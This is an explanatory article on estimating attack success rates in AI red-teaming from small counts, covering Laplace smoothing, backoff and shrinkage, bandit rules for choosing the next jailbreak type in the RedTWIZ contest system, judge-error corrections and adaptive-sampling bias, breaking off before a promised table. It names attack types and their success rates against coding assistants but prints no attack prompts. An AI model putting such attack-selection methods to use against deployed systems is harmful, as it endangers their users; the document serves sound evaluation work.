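# Estimating attack success rates from few attempts: Laplace smoothing and backoff to pooled rates in red-teaming

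## Counting attack successes, smoothing them and backing off

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find out how it fails before malicious attackers do. Much of it now measures an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeed. The counts behind this rate are often small, because a team spreads its attacks over kinds of harm, kinds of attack and the models under test, and most combinations end up with very few attacks or none. Statisticians have worked on small counts for more than two centuries, and two of their remedies are simple enough to do by hand. Laplace smoothing adds a couple of imaginary observations to the real ones. Backoff replaces a rate based on too few observations with a rate computed over a larger group.

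### Attempts, judges and cells

An attempt is one attack run against a target model, plus a verdict of success or failure. The verdict comes from a judge, which may be a person, a program that searches the response for certain strings, or another language model. People use "attack success rate" (ASR) for both the probability that an attempt succeeds, written θ, and the estimate of θ calculated from counts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that much confusion in red-teaming comes from failing to distinguish the two. They say a published ASR is only an estimate, and is meaningful once the team has specified the attack goals, conditions and success criterion that θ refers to.

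The usual reference for the definition is Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark for automated red-teaming. A red-teaming method g produces N test cases x₁, …, x_N meant to elicit a harmful behaviour y from a target model f. The model answers each test case with a completion of at most T tokens, f_T(xᵢ), and a classifier c returns 1 if the completion shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Then

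ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) Σ c(f_T(xᵢ), y),

which is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Mazeika and colleagues fixed T at 512 because they found that this setting alone could change the ASR by up to 30% under the string-matching judges of earlier work. They also had the models generate deterministically, so that running a test case twice gives the same completion. Chance enters their ASR only through the choice of test cases. In studies that sample responses at random, it enters through the responses as well.

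Some studies count a goal as met when at least one of N attempts succeeds. The resulting rate, ASR@N, differs from θ. For one prompt with independent attempts, it equals 1 − (1 − θ)^N, which rises quickly with N. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with θ = 0.01 has about a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts. They chose 392 because of a published comparison between a score of 0.89, which in effect counted any success among 392 responses, and a score of 0.31, which was based on one response per prompt. ASR without the N means the rate for a single attempt.

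A context is whatever an estimate is conditioned on, such as the harm category, the attack type or the target model. A cell is one combination of contexts, with its own count of attempts n and successes s. Each added context multiplies the number of cells, which leaves fewer attempts for each one. HarmBench has seven semantic categories of harm, and its first evaluation ran 18 methods against 33 models and defences. A team with only 300 attempts would average about 43 per harm category. Splitting each category by method would make 126 cells, with an average of 2.4 attempts each. Splitting those by target would make 4,158 cells, and at least 3,858 of them would be empty.

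Even large datasets can have few examples per category. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks on twelve combinations of model size and safety training, with at least 1,151 attacks on each. But reviewers tagged only 500 attacks on each of two models by topic, giving each attack up to two of 20 topics. That leaves an average of at most 50 attacks per topic for each model, and some topics were far rarer than others. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a widely used set of 160 prompts, with ten in each of 16 categories. The problem also occurs outside red-teaming. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark of around 300 problems, has 23 categories, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that some contain fewer than three problems.

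### The raw rate and its spread

The obvious estimate for a cell is its raw rate, s/n. If the attempts are independent and share the same θ, each has variance θ(1 − θ). The sum of n attempts has variance nθ(1 − θ), and dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n², so the raw rate has variance

θ(1 − θ)/n.

Halving the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) takes four times as many attempts. With θ = 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.2 for four attempts, as large as the rate itself, and 0.02 for 400 attempts.

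The raw rate is right on average, but in a cell with four attempts it can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. When θ = 0.2, it is 0% about 41% of the time. With no attempts, it is undefined.

The usual error bar fails in the same case. Evaluators don't know θ, so they put the raw rate into the variance formula, which gives an estimated standard error of √[(s/n)(1 − s/n)/n]. After four failures in four attempts this is exactly zero, as if the team were certain that the attack never works. Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals built from this standard error on simulated evaluations in which they knew the true rate. Even with 100 observations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. The researchers recommend either the Wilson interval, a classical correction for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian interval comes from the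 same calculation as Laplace's estimate, and for four failures in four attempts it runs from about 0.5% to 52%.

### Deriving Laplace's rule

The uniform prior treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, so its probability density is 1 over the whole interval. Given θ, a particular sequence of s successes and n − s failures has probability θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s). Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by this likelihood and rescales the product so that it integrates to 1. This gives the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of θ is after the attempts. The posterior is proportional to θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s), so it is a Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) distribution.

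The probability that the next attempt succeeds is the mean of this distribution. To find it, use the standard integral

∫₀¹ θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s) dθ = s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)!

The mean has one more factor of θ inside the integral, and the integral above as its divisor:

[(s + 1)!(n − s)!/(n + 2)!] ÷ [s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)!] = (s + 1)/(n + 2).

Laplace smoothing, also known as add-one smoothing, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, called pseudo-counts, to the record before dividing successes by attempts. No successes in four attempts gives 1/6, or about 17%. An untested cell gives 1/2. Forty successes in 400 attempts gives 41/402, or 10.2%, close to the raw 10%.

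The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found the formula, known as the "rule of succession", in the eighteenth century. He used it to calculate the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow, which are about 1.8 million to one for someone who knows only that it has risen every day for 5,000 years. Critics ridiculed him for this, although he had added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons.

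His caveat matters for red-teaming too. The rule applies when a person knows that success and failure are both possible and knows nothing else about the rate, but a tester usually knows more. If a model has refused a thousand similar requests, 50% is a poor starting guess for the next kind of request. The derivation also assumes that θ is fixed and that attempts are independent given θ. Attempts are not independent in this way when an attacker revises each one after seeing the result of the last.

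Other starting guesses need only a small change. Replace the uniform prior with a Beta(a, b) prior, whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1). Multiplying by the likelihood adds s to the first parameter and n − s to the second, so the posterior is Beta(s + a, n − s + b), with mean

(s + a)/(n + a + b).

This step is called Beta-binomial updating, and Laplace's rule is the case a = b = 1. The same estimate can be written as a weighted average:

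[n/(n + a + b)] × (s/n) + [(a + b)/(n + a + b)] × [a/(a + b)].

The smoothed estimate is a weighted average of the raw rate s/n and the prior mean a/(a + b), and the weight on the raw rate grows with n. The sum a + b is the strength of the prior, measured in attempts. With a = 1 and b = 9, the prior mean is 10% and the strength is ten attempts. No successes in four attempts then gives an estimate of 1/14, or about 7%, compared with about 17% under Laplace's rule.

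Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior throughout so that the data, rather than anyone's expectations, determine the error bars, and they warn that a more informative prior can introduce unwanted bias. The uniform prior is a reasonable default for a benchmark with a hundred items. In a cell with four attempts, though, its two pseudo-counts make up a third of the total and move the estimate a third of the way towards 50%, even if nobody expects the true rate to be near 50%.

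### Pooling, backoff and shrinkage

A better prior mean may be available from the neighbouring cells. The pooled rate over a group of cells is the total of their successes divided by the total of their attempts:

p = Σsᵢ / Σnᵢ.

A busy cell counts for more in this ratio than a sparse one. Threshold backoff uses the pooled rate wherever a cell has too few attempts of its own:

estimate = p if n < m, and the local estimate if n ≥ m,

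where the local estimate is the cell's own raw or smoothed rate and m is a minimum count that the analyst picks. Shrinkage, or partial pooling, blends the two rates:

estimate = [n/(n + k)] × (s/n) + [k/(n + k)] × p.

A cell with no attempts gets the pooled rate p. The estimate is again the weighted average from the Beta prior, with p as the prior mean and k as the prior's strength.

For example, a cell might have two successes in four attempts, in a group with 30 successes in 200 attempts, so that p = 0.15. Backoff with m = 5 gives 0.15, and shrinkage with k = 10 gives 0.25. If a fifth attempt succeeds and p stays at 0.15, backoff switches to the cell's raw rate and the estimate rises to 0.60, while the shrinkage estimate rises to 0.30.

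Researchers in other fields make the same choices. *Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling for Tailoring Metric Thresholds* (2018), a study of software quality, fits one model to all files together, then a separate model to each of 115 projects, then a partially pooled model that adjusts each project's estimate using the global one.

The right size for k depends on how much the true success rates differ between cells. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), which studies small demographic groups rather than attacks, derives a local weight of τ²/(τ² + σ²). Here τ² is the variance of the true values between groups and σ² is the sampling variance of the group's own estimate. Replacing σ² with θ(1 − θ)/n turns this weight into n/(n + k), with k = θ(1 − θ)/τ². If rates are around 0.2, k is 16 when their standard deviation between cells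 is 0.1 and 4 when it is 0.2. These values are only a rough guide, because the derivation assumes normally distributed estimates and estimates from four attempts are not normally distributed. In practice, analysts set k by hand or fit it to the data.

All of this assumes that the cells are roughly exchangeable, meaning that nothing known beforehand suggests which of them has the higher rate. If a team already knows that one attack type is much stronger than the rest, pulling its estimate towards the common average discards that knowledge. A more elaborate model can keep it. In *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) partially pool estimates at several levels at once, so that items inform their subdomain and subdomains inform their domain. They recommend this especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, and warn that models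 that treat each group separately tend to overstate differences.

### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Three quantities describe how far an estimate goes wrong. Bias is its average error over repeated samples, variance is its spread over those samples, and mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Take a cell with four attempts and a true rate of 0.1:

| Estimate | Average value | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
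|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate, s/4 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Laplace, (s + 1)/6 | 0.233 | 0.133 | 0.0100 | 0.0278 |

Smoothing cuts the variance by more than half, but it is still less accurate than the raw rate here because it pulls a low rate towards 50%. It would be more accurate if the true rate were near one half. Pooling also reduces variance but adds bias, and both effects are larger. A pooled rate of 0.15 from 200 attempts has a standard deviation of only about 0.025. But if the true rate in one cell is 0.40, the pooled rate is wrong by about 0.25 for that cell, and more attempts in the other cells will not reduce that error.

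Judge errors also bias the ASR. If the judge catches a share TPR of the real successes and counts a share FPR of the failures as successes, the expected ASR is TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge's TPR and FPR differ between the models, the average ASR is 0.60 for one and 0.46 for the other. Human judgments can't be treated as ground truth either. When Ganguli and colleagues had four people rate the same attacks, their agreement was 0.32 for five-point ratings and 0.49 for success or failure, where 1 is perfect agreement. Smoothing and pooling treat s as a correct count, so they don't correct for judge errors.

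### Choosing the next attack and reporting a risk

A red team uses its estimates of attack success rates to choose the next attack and to report how vulnerable a model is. An error that has little effect on the choice of attack can still make the report seriously inaccurate.

Choosing between attacks depends only on the order of their estimated success rates. When every attack has had the same number of attempts, Laplace smoothing does not change that order, because for s successes in n attempts, (s + 1)/(n + 2) rises with s just as s/n does. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proves more generally that, with a uniform prior and equal numbers of trials, Bayesian estimates rank models in the same order as plain averages. Smoothing can change the order when the numbers of attempts differ. One success in one attempt ranks above eight in ten on the raw rate (100% to 80%) but below it after smoothing (67%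 to 75%). An untested attack, with a smoothed rate of 50%, ranks above one with four successes in ten attempts, at 42%. The 50% is probably far too high, but trying the untested attack because of it does little harm, since the next few attempts will correct the estimate. Estimates that are too low last longer, because an attack that fails at first through bad luck may never be tried again.

A reported figure gets no such correction. If a team makes two attempts in each of the 126 cells of category and method, and all 252 fail, Laplace smoothing puts the attack success rate at 1/4 in every cell. Smoothing the pooled count instead gives 1/254, or 0.4%. Both calculations are correct, but nobody should publish the table of 25% rates as a finding about the model.

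Reported rates also tend to be compared with thresholds. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a safety limit of 25% on some test and ask whether 24.9% is harmless and 25.1% risky. A point estimate cannot settle this, especially in a small cell. One success in four attempts is exactly 25%, but the Bayesian 95% interval runs from about 5% to 72%. One response is to report nothing for small samples. The software package evalstats, described in Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), reports no statistics below 15 observations, a cutoff that Arawjo says is only loosely informed by his simulations. Such a minimum protects readers from noise, but it would leave nearly every cell in the grids above blank.

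A report also has to specify which attacks its success rate covers. *New Report*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two require different uncertainty calculations, and the margins are larger for the wider population. A red team likewise has to choose whether its rate describes the prompts it ran or the attacks that users might make. A team that only wants to prove that a failure can happen doesn't need a rate, since one confirmed success is enough.

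Favoring attacks that have already succeeded can also make the reported success rate misleading. Suppose one attack type succeeds 60% of the time and another 10%. A team that spends 90 of its 100 attempts on the stronger attack will get a pooled rate near 55%, compared with near 35% if it had split its attempts evenly between the same two attacks on the same model.

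## RedTWIZ: seven attack types, ten categories and 200 attempts

Some red teams deliberately favour successful attacks because they want to win a competition. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that a group at NOVA University of Lisbon entered in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, where five university teams attacked coding assistants built by five other teams. The system chooses one of seven attack types for each attempt. One of the selection rules the group tested uses the same calculation as Laplace smoothing, and the published counts for that rule include one cell with two attempts and two cells with none.

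*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) sets out the contest's rules. In every tournament, each attacking team held 200 scored conversations with each defender. A conversation could earn at most one point, so it counts as one attempt. From the second tournament onwards, 200 unscored "probing" conversations came first, so that attackers could learn about the target. The organisers shuffled the teams' identities before each tournament, so the target was unknown when probing began. They banned manual changes between probing and scoring but let systems adapt on their own. They also marked down teams whose successful attacks resembled one another, so an official score is not simply an ASR.

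### Four ways to pick the next attack

Horal and colleagues treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler has to balance playing the best machine so far against trying neglected ones to learn more about their odds. In the probing stage, RedTWIZ rotated through its seven attack types, giving each 28 or 29 attempts. For the scored stage, the group compared four rules.

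- Round robin keeps up the rotation and ignores the results.
- Epsilon-greedy picks the type with the highest raw rate so far, except that with probability ε it picks a type at random. The group set ε to 0.3.
- Upper confidence bound (UCB) adds a bonus for uncertainty to each raw rate and picks the highest total.
- Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each type's success rate, draws one random value from each distribution, and picks the type with the highest draw.

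The UCB total for attack type i is

sᵢ/nᵢ + c√(ln n / nᵢ),

where n is the number of attempts so far over all types and nᵢ is the number with type i. The group set c to 2. The bonus shrinks as a type accumulates attempts, and it grows slowly for types that the planner leaves alone.

Thompson sampling starts every attack type at Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior behind Laplace's rule. After s successes in n attempts, the distribution is Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1), and its mean is the Laplace estimate, (s + 1)/(n + 2). Thompson sampling then draws a random value from each type's distribution and picks the type with the highest draw. A type with few attempts has a wide distribution, so it will sometimes be picked over a type with a better record.

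### What the rules scored

The group simulated the contest against three general-purpose models. These were the ASRs in the scored stage, with 200 attempts for each combination:

| Target | Round robin | Epsilon-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct | 78% | 85% | 84% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 29% | 57% | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 80% | 85% | 87.5% | 87% |

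Learning from results clearly helped against Claude. Against LLaMA, the evidence is weaker than it looks because the 78% for round robin seems to be an error. The successes listed for the seven attack types add up to 164, not the printed 156, and 164 out of 200 is 82%. At 82%, round robin is two or three points behind the other rules. The difference between two rates near 84%, each from 200 attempts, has a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, so a gap of this size could easily be chance.

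Most attack types worked most of the time against LLaMA, so a planner had little to gain by choosing well among them. Against Claude, RedTreez succeeded far more often than the other types. UCB used it for 136 of its 200 attempts and succeeded in 74% of them, while no other type succeeded more than 50% of the time in that run. Thompson sampling used RedTreez 198 times. The group had developed RedTreez in conversations with the same Claude model and had reason to expect it to do well there, so the seven types were not exchangeable against it.

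Horal and colleagues chose UCB for the tournaments. It did well against all three models and kept more attack types in use, which they wanted because the real defenders were unknown.

### Two successes in two attempts, and cells with none

The Thompson run against LLaMA shows how smoothing affects real counts. The counts below cover only the scored stage. The planner also had its probing results, but anyone who sees only the final table has only these counts to work from.

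| Attack type | Thompson run | Raw rate | Laplace | Round-robin run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Completion | 105/121 | 87% | 86% | 24/28 (86%) |
| MRT-Ferret | 24/28 | 86% | 83% | 25/28 (89%) |
| Red-DAT | 22/27 | 81% | 79% | 24/29 (83%) |
| Security Events Exploit | 15/22 | 68% | 67% | 23/29 (79%) |
| Code Translation | 2/2 | 100% | 75% | 27/29 (93%) |
| RedTreez | 0/0 | undefined | 50% | 25/28 (89%) |
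| Utility Coding Exploit | 0/0 | undefined | 50% | 16/29 (55%) |

Code Translation has the highest raw rate, 100%, because both its attempts succeeded. Laplace smoothing lowers it to 75%, behind Code Completion at 86%. The smoothed order is more cautious, since an attack with a true rate of 75% will succeed twice in a row 56% of the time, but it isn't evidence that Code Completion is the better attack. Across the other three runs, Code Translation succeeded in 59 of 68 attempts and Code Completion in 201 of 232, which is 87% for both. If Code Translation's true rate is about 87%, its raw rate is 13 points too high and its Laplace estimate is 12 points too low. Shrinking towards the run's pooled rate of 84%, with a strength of ten attempts, would give (2 + 8.4)/12, or 87%, but one cell isn't enough to show that a strength of ten is right in general.

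Thompson sampling would still sometimes rank Code Translation above Code Completion, despite their smoothed estimates of 75% and 86%. If the planner had only these counts, a draw from Code Translation's Beta(3, 1) would beat one from Code Completion's Beta(106, 17) about 36% of the time. Even an untested type would beat Code Completion in 14% of draws. A low smoothed estimate therefore does less harm in the planner than in a report, because the planner can still choose that attack type.

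The two empty cells need a fallback, which is 50% for both under Laplace smoothing and 84% for both under the pooled rate. Judging by the round-robin run, Utility Coding Exploit succeeds about 55% of the time and RedTreez about 89%. Laplace smoothing is therefore off by 5 points for Utility Coding Exploit and 39 for RedTreez, while the pooled rate is off by 29 and 5. The round-robin rates are uncertain by 6 to 9 points (one standard deviation), which is too little to change which fallback is closer for each attack. A reader couldn't tell from the scored counts which fallback to use for which cell.

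Data from earlier tests could have helped. Before the simulation, the group had tested Utility Coding Exploit on its own against LLaMA and measured an ASR of 57.5%. It had also tested RedTreez with two attacking models and measured 79% and 85%. Backing off to each attack's earlier ASR would have given roughly correct estimates for both attacks. It would have been much more accurate than Laplace smoothing for RedTreez, and much more accurate than the pooled rate for Utility Coding Exploit.

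### Ten categories for each attack type

For the third tournament, RedTWIZ also learned to choose among ten categories of harm, such as worms, ransomware and phishing. Five of the seven attack types used these categories. The category planner kept a separate record for each attack type, so a success with ransomware under one type did not count towards ransomware under another. Five types with ten categories each make 50 cells. Even if all 200 scored attempts went to these five types, each cell would average only four attempts, and the probing stage could add about three more per cell.

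Horal and colleagues kept UCB for choosing the attack type and tried all four rules for choosing the category, again with LLaMA as the target. The attack success rate was 84% with round robin, 85% with UCB, 86.5% with Thompson sampling and 87.5% with epsilon-greedy. UCB barely distinguished between categories, giving each between 8.7% and 11.6% of the attempts. Those percentages are consistent with 12 to 16 attempts per category out of 138, or an average of fewer than three for each combination of attack type and category.

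The bonus explains why. Suppose one attack type has had 40 attempts, four in each category, and c is again 2. Every category has a bonus of 2√(ln 40 / 4), or 1.92, while raw rates range from 0 to 1. A category with four successes in four attempts has a raw rate 0.25 higher than one with three successes in four. After two more attempts in the leading category, even if both succeed, its bonus has dropped by more than 0.25, and the other category gets the next attempt. With so few attempts, UCB is still exploring when the attempts run out.

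Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling each favoured one category, but not the same one. Epsilon-greedy made 24% of its attempts with worms, while Thompson sampling made 27% with ransomware and only 10.5% with worms. Both rules attacked the same target model, so if one category had been much easier than the rest, both should have tended to find it. Their choices may be due more to luck in the first few attempts than to differences in difficulty. The group picked epsilon-greedy for the tournament because it had the highest ASR, but its lead over round robin is only about one standard deviation of the difference.

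Pooling each category's attempts across all five attack types would have given the category planner about 14 attempts per category, instead of about three per cell. At a true rate of 85%, this cuts the standard deviation of the raw rate from about 21 percentage points to 10. UCB would still not have been decisive, because with c = 2 its bonus would have been about 1.2. A smaller c would have helped more. For the other rules, blending each cell's rate with its category's rate over all attack types might have reduced the influence of early luck. This would help only if a category that is easy under one attack tends to be easy under others, which is something to test before pooling.

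The entries in one of the paper's tables must be shares of attempts or of successes, because every column adds up to 100%, although the caption describes them as attack success rates by category for each of five tournament defenders. Reading them as success rates would badly misjudge the defenders. For example, the defender that lost about 66% of its conversations has no entry above 25.5%.

### How choosing by results biases the rates

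A planner that returns to successful attacks can also bias the raw success rates. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that every option's raw rate is too low on average if the planner meets two conditions. First, a better record for an option must never make the planner less likely to pick it. Second, when the planner passes over an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it picks. Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy and a common version of UCB all meet both conditions.

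The smallest example has two attacks and three attempts. Each attack gets one attempt, and the third goes to whichever has the better record, or to attack A if they are level. Suppose both have a true rate of 50%. The first two results have four equally likely combinations:

- If both succeed, A goes again, and its raw rate is 75% on average.
- If only A succeeds, A goes again, and the average is also 75%.
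- If both fail, A goes again, and the average is 25%.
- If only B succeeds, B goes again, and A stays at 0%.

A's raw rate therefore averages 43.75%, although its true rate is 50%. An early success leads to more attempts, which pull the rate back down towards the true one, but after an early failure there may be no more attempts to correct the low rate. In general, A's bias in this example is −θ_A(1 − θ_A)θ_B/2.

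*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) confirms that the bias is downward for greedy selection, UCB and Thompson sampling when the number of attempts is fixed in advance. In its simulations, three options with different true averages shared 200 draws, and the sample means of all three were biased low. The result depends on the fixed budget. If a team instead stops using an attack at its first success, the raw rate for an attack with a true rate of 50% will average about 69%.

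The bias also reverses when a team reports only its best attack. Nie and colleagues explain that the rate for each named attack is too low on average, but whichever attack comes top probably had some luck. MRT-Ferret led the epsilon-greedy run against LLaMA with ten successes in ten attempts. Its success rates in the other three runs were 74%, 86% and 89%.

The planner's choices don't change the formula for the posterior in a Bayesian analysis. They are based on results already recorded, so given those results, the probability of each choice doesn't depend on the unknown θ and cancels out of Bayes' theorem. Laplace's estimate is therefore still the posterior mean, but that doesn't make it any less biased over repeated runs.

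Nie and colleagues tested three bias corrections in simulations with 8 to 40 draws. Data splitting takes two draws each time the planner picks an option, using one to guide later choices and the other to estimate the rate. This removes the bias but leaves half the data out of the estimate, and the mean squared error was 1% to 35% higher than with no correction. Weighting each result by one over the probability of picking that option also removes the bias, but it multiplied the mean squared error by 2.4 to 4. The third method estimates the rates as the values that make the results most likely, given which options the planner picked. It left at most 18% of the original bias and reduced the mean squared error in every test, by up to 60%. To use it, an analyst has to know the selection rule and add random noise to its choices during data collection.

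The contest's two stages give RedTWIZ a simpler remedy. The probing stage uses round robin, which picks attack types regardless of earlier results, so its raw rates don't have this bias. Each rate comes from only 28 or 29 attempts, but a team could report the rates unadjusted and try to win in the scored stage.

A larger problem is that the pooled rate depends on how often each attack type is tried. Against Claude, the same seven attack types have a pooled rate of 29% under round robin and 70.5% under Thompson sampling. About 99% of the attempts under Thompson sampling used RedTreez, so the pooled rate is close to RedTreez's own rate. It would be a very poor fallback for the five types that Thompson sampling never used.

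The UCB run gives an idea of how bad these estimates could be. UCB never picked three of the types against Claude in the scored stage. Assuming that it counted the probing results, each of the three had about 28 attempts and, by the end of the run, a bonus of about 0.93. Their totals, rate plus bonus, must have been lower than RedTreez's, which was about 1.12, so their raw rates in probing were probably below 20%. Laplace's 50% would be far too high for them, and 70.5% would be worse. The group's earlier tests wouldn't have helped this time either, since they put the same three types between 31.5% and 53% against Claude. A pooled rate that gives each attack type equal weight avoids the distortion, but it needs a usable estimate for every type, including those with no attempts.

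### Who decides what counts as a success

In the simulations, two judge models decided which attempts had succeeded. One looked for malicious code and the other for malicious explanations. When Horal and colleagues tested the code judge on labelled conversations, it caught 75% of the real successes (TPR = 0.75), 88.2% of the conversations it flagged were real successes, and 79.3% of its verdicts were correct. These figures imply that about 59% of the test conversations were successes and that the judge wrongly flagged about 14.5% of the failures (FPR ≈ 0.145).

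The expected ASR is TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ). Solving for θ gives a correction that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978:

θ = (observed ASR − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

For the observed 84% against LLaMA, this gives (0.84 − 0.145)/(0.75 − 0.145), or 115%, which is impossible. A judge with these error rates could not flag more than 75% of conversations even if every attack succeeded. The judge's error rates in the simulation must have differed from those in the test. The second judge may be part of the reason, if a conversation counted as a success whenever either judge flagged it. The test conversations also came from the contest's own defenders, not from LLaMA.

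Chouldechova and colleagues warn about this kind of mismatch, citing a model whose way of refusing misled judges that rarely made the same mistake on other models. They also note that some attacks may provoke nonsensical responses that judges count as successes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that an evaluator can reuse a judge's measured error rates on another model only if the judge behaves the same way on both.

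The correction is also noisy. Dividing by TPR − FPR, here 0.605, multiplies the standard deviation by about 1.65, so a corrected rate needs 2.7 times as many attempts to be as precise as an uncorrected one, even if the error rates are known exactly. The result becomes less stable as TPR gets closer to FPR. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, reports the uncorrected rate as its main result and the corrected one, bounded between 0 and 1, as a sensitivity check. That seems sensible, but for LLaMA the bounded figure would be 100%, which by itself would not show readers that the correction had failed.

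Judge errors do more harm when a planner learns from them. If the judge overcounts successes for one attack type, the planner will use that type more, producing more false successes. The group therefore chose a code judge with few false alarms, accepting that it would miss a quarter of the real successes.

The tournaments used different judges. Sahai and colleagues describe how a program first scanned each conversation for vulnerable code and counted any conversation it flagged as a success. Three cybersecurity experts then labelled each remaining conversation, and the majority label decided the result. No success was counted twice, so the two counts can be added. Against Defender 4 in the second tournament, the tool flagged 92 of RedTWIZ's 200 attempts and the experts found another 39 successes. The paper lists the experts' share as 19.5% of all attempts, but they reviewed only the remaining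 108 and counted 36% of those as successes. Across all five defenders, the tool flagged about four in five of RedTWIZ's successes, including all 60 against Defender 1.

Neither kind of label is very reliable. Goyal, Sahai and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Adversarial Arena*, a later paper on the contest, that such tools tend to produce false alarms and that checking the flagged code by hand wasn't feasible. They also publish the experts' votes on 3,900 conversations. The majority voted "success" in 593 of these, but 369 of those decisions were two to one. Agreement between the experts was 0.385 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

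In a small cell, one doubtful label can matter more than the choice of estimator. RedTWIZ used Red-DAT against Defender 5 12 times and had one success, which the tool flagged. The raw rate is 8.3% and the Laplace estimate is 2/14, or 14%. If experts would have judged that flag a false alarm, the count becomes 0 in 12 and the Laplace estimate falls to 7%. Nobody has published the tool's false-alarm rate for these conversations. If it were 5%, a set of 12 clean conversations would still produce at least one flag 46% of the time.

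A cell with no recorded successes may not be safe if the judge misses many successful attacks. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of customer-transaction agents rather than red-teaming, found that an automated judge recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. It concludes that a 0% rate from such a judge can't put any limit on the true rate without independent human labels. Suppose a judge catches a fifth of successful attacks and never raises a false alarm. An attack that works 30% of the time would then show no successes in 12 attempts 48% of the time, compared with 1.4% under a perfect judge. With no recorded successes in 12 attempts, Laplace smoothing would estimate a 7% success rate under either judge.

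## Bayesian-Agent: add-one smoothing tested against raw rates

Laplace smoothing pulls every estimate towards 50%, which helps in some cells and does harm in others. *Bayesian-Agent* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) works out when it helps and when it harms, and also tests smoothed success rates against raw ones. The system is built to manage an AI agent's skills, which are written instructions that the agent reuses from task to task, rather than for red-teaming. It keeps, repairs or retires each skill based on the skill's record of successes and failures. Unlike a successful attack, a success here is a good outcome, but the counts are as sparse as a red team's and the arithmetic is the same.

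### Where add-one smoothing beats the raw rate

Take a cell with n attempts and a true rate θ, and write v for θ(1 − θ). The raw rate has no bias, so its mean squared error is just its variance, v/n. The Laplace estimate divides by n + 2, so its variance is nv/(n + 2)². Its bias is

(nθ + 1)/(n + 2) − θ = (1 − 2θ)/(n + 2).

Since (1 − 2θ)² equals 1 − 4v, adding the squared bias to the variance gives a mean squared error of

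(nv + 1 − 4v)/(n + 2)².

Smoothing does at least as well as the raw rate when this is no more than v/n. Multiplying both sides by n(n + 2)² gives

n²v + n − 4nv ≤ n²v + 4nv + 4v.

The n²v terms cancel, which leaves n ≤ (8n + 4)v, or

θ(1 − θ) ≥ n/(8n + 4).

With five attempts, the right-hand side is 5/44, and the condition holds for true rates between about 13% and 87%. The true rate for a well-defended model is likely to be below that range. If attacks on it succeed 2% of the time, the Laplace estimate after five attempts averages 15.7%, and its mean squared error is more than five times that of the raw rate.

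The lower limit rises slightly with n, from 9.2% for a single attempt towards 14.6% for very many. At a 2% rate, smoothing therefore has a higher error than the raw rate for any number of attempts, but the difference becomes small as attempts increase. With 400 attempts, the mean squared error of the Laplace estimate is 11% higher than that of the raw rate.

Other pseudo-counts move the range without removing the problem. With a imaginary successes and b imaginary failures, the mean squared error is

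[nθ(1 − θ) + (a − (a + b)θ)²]/(n + a + b)².

No fixed a and b above zero can beat the raw rate at every true rate, because when an attack never works, the raw rate is exactly right and any added success makes the estimate too high. *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method* (Nguyen, Pal and Dang, 2026) therefore also compares worst cases. The worst-case error is smallest when a = b = √n/2, which gives the same mean squared error at every true rate. For four attempts this is Laplace's rule, and the mean squared error is 1/36, or 0.0278. The estimate typically misses by about 17 percentage points, whether the true rate is 1% or 50%. An error that large may be acceptable to someone who thinks any rate is possible, but it makes the estimate useless for measuring a rate near 2%.

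The result also depends on how one measures error. An error of five percentage points matters more when the true rate is 1% than when it is 50%, so Nguyen and colleagues also try dividing the squared error by θ(1 − θ). On this measure, the raw rate has an expected error of 1/n at every true rate, while the expected error of any estimator with fixed pseudo-counts has no upper limit. The raw rate does well here partly because it is 0% when every attempt fails, but 0% is not a sensible estimate of the chance that the next attempt succeeds.

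### Five failures in five attempts

The table shows the estimated success rate under different priors for a cell with no successes in five attempts. The last two columns give the typical error (root mean squared error) over repeated sets of five attempts, for true rates of 2% and 30%.

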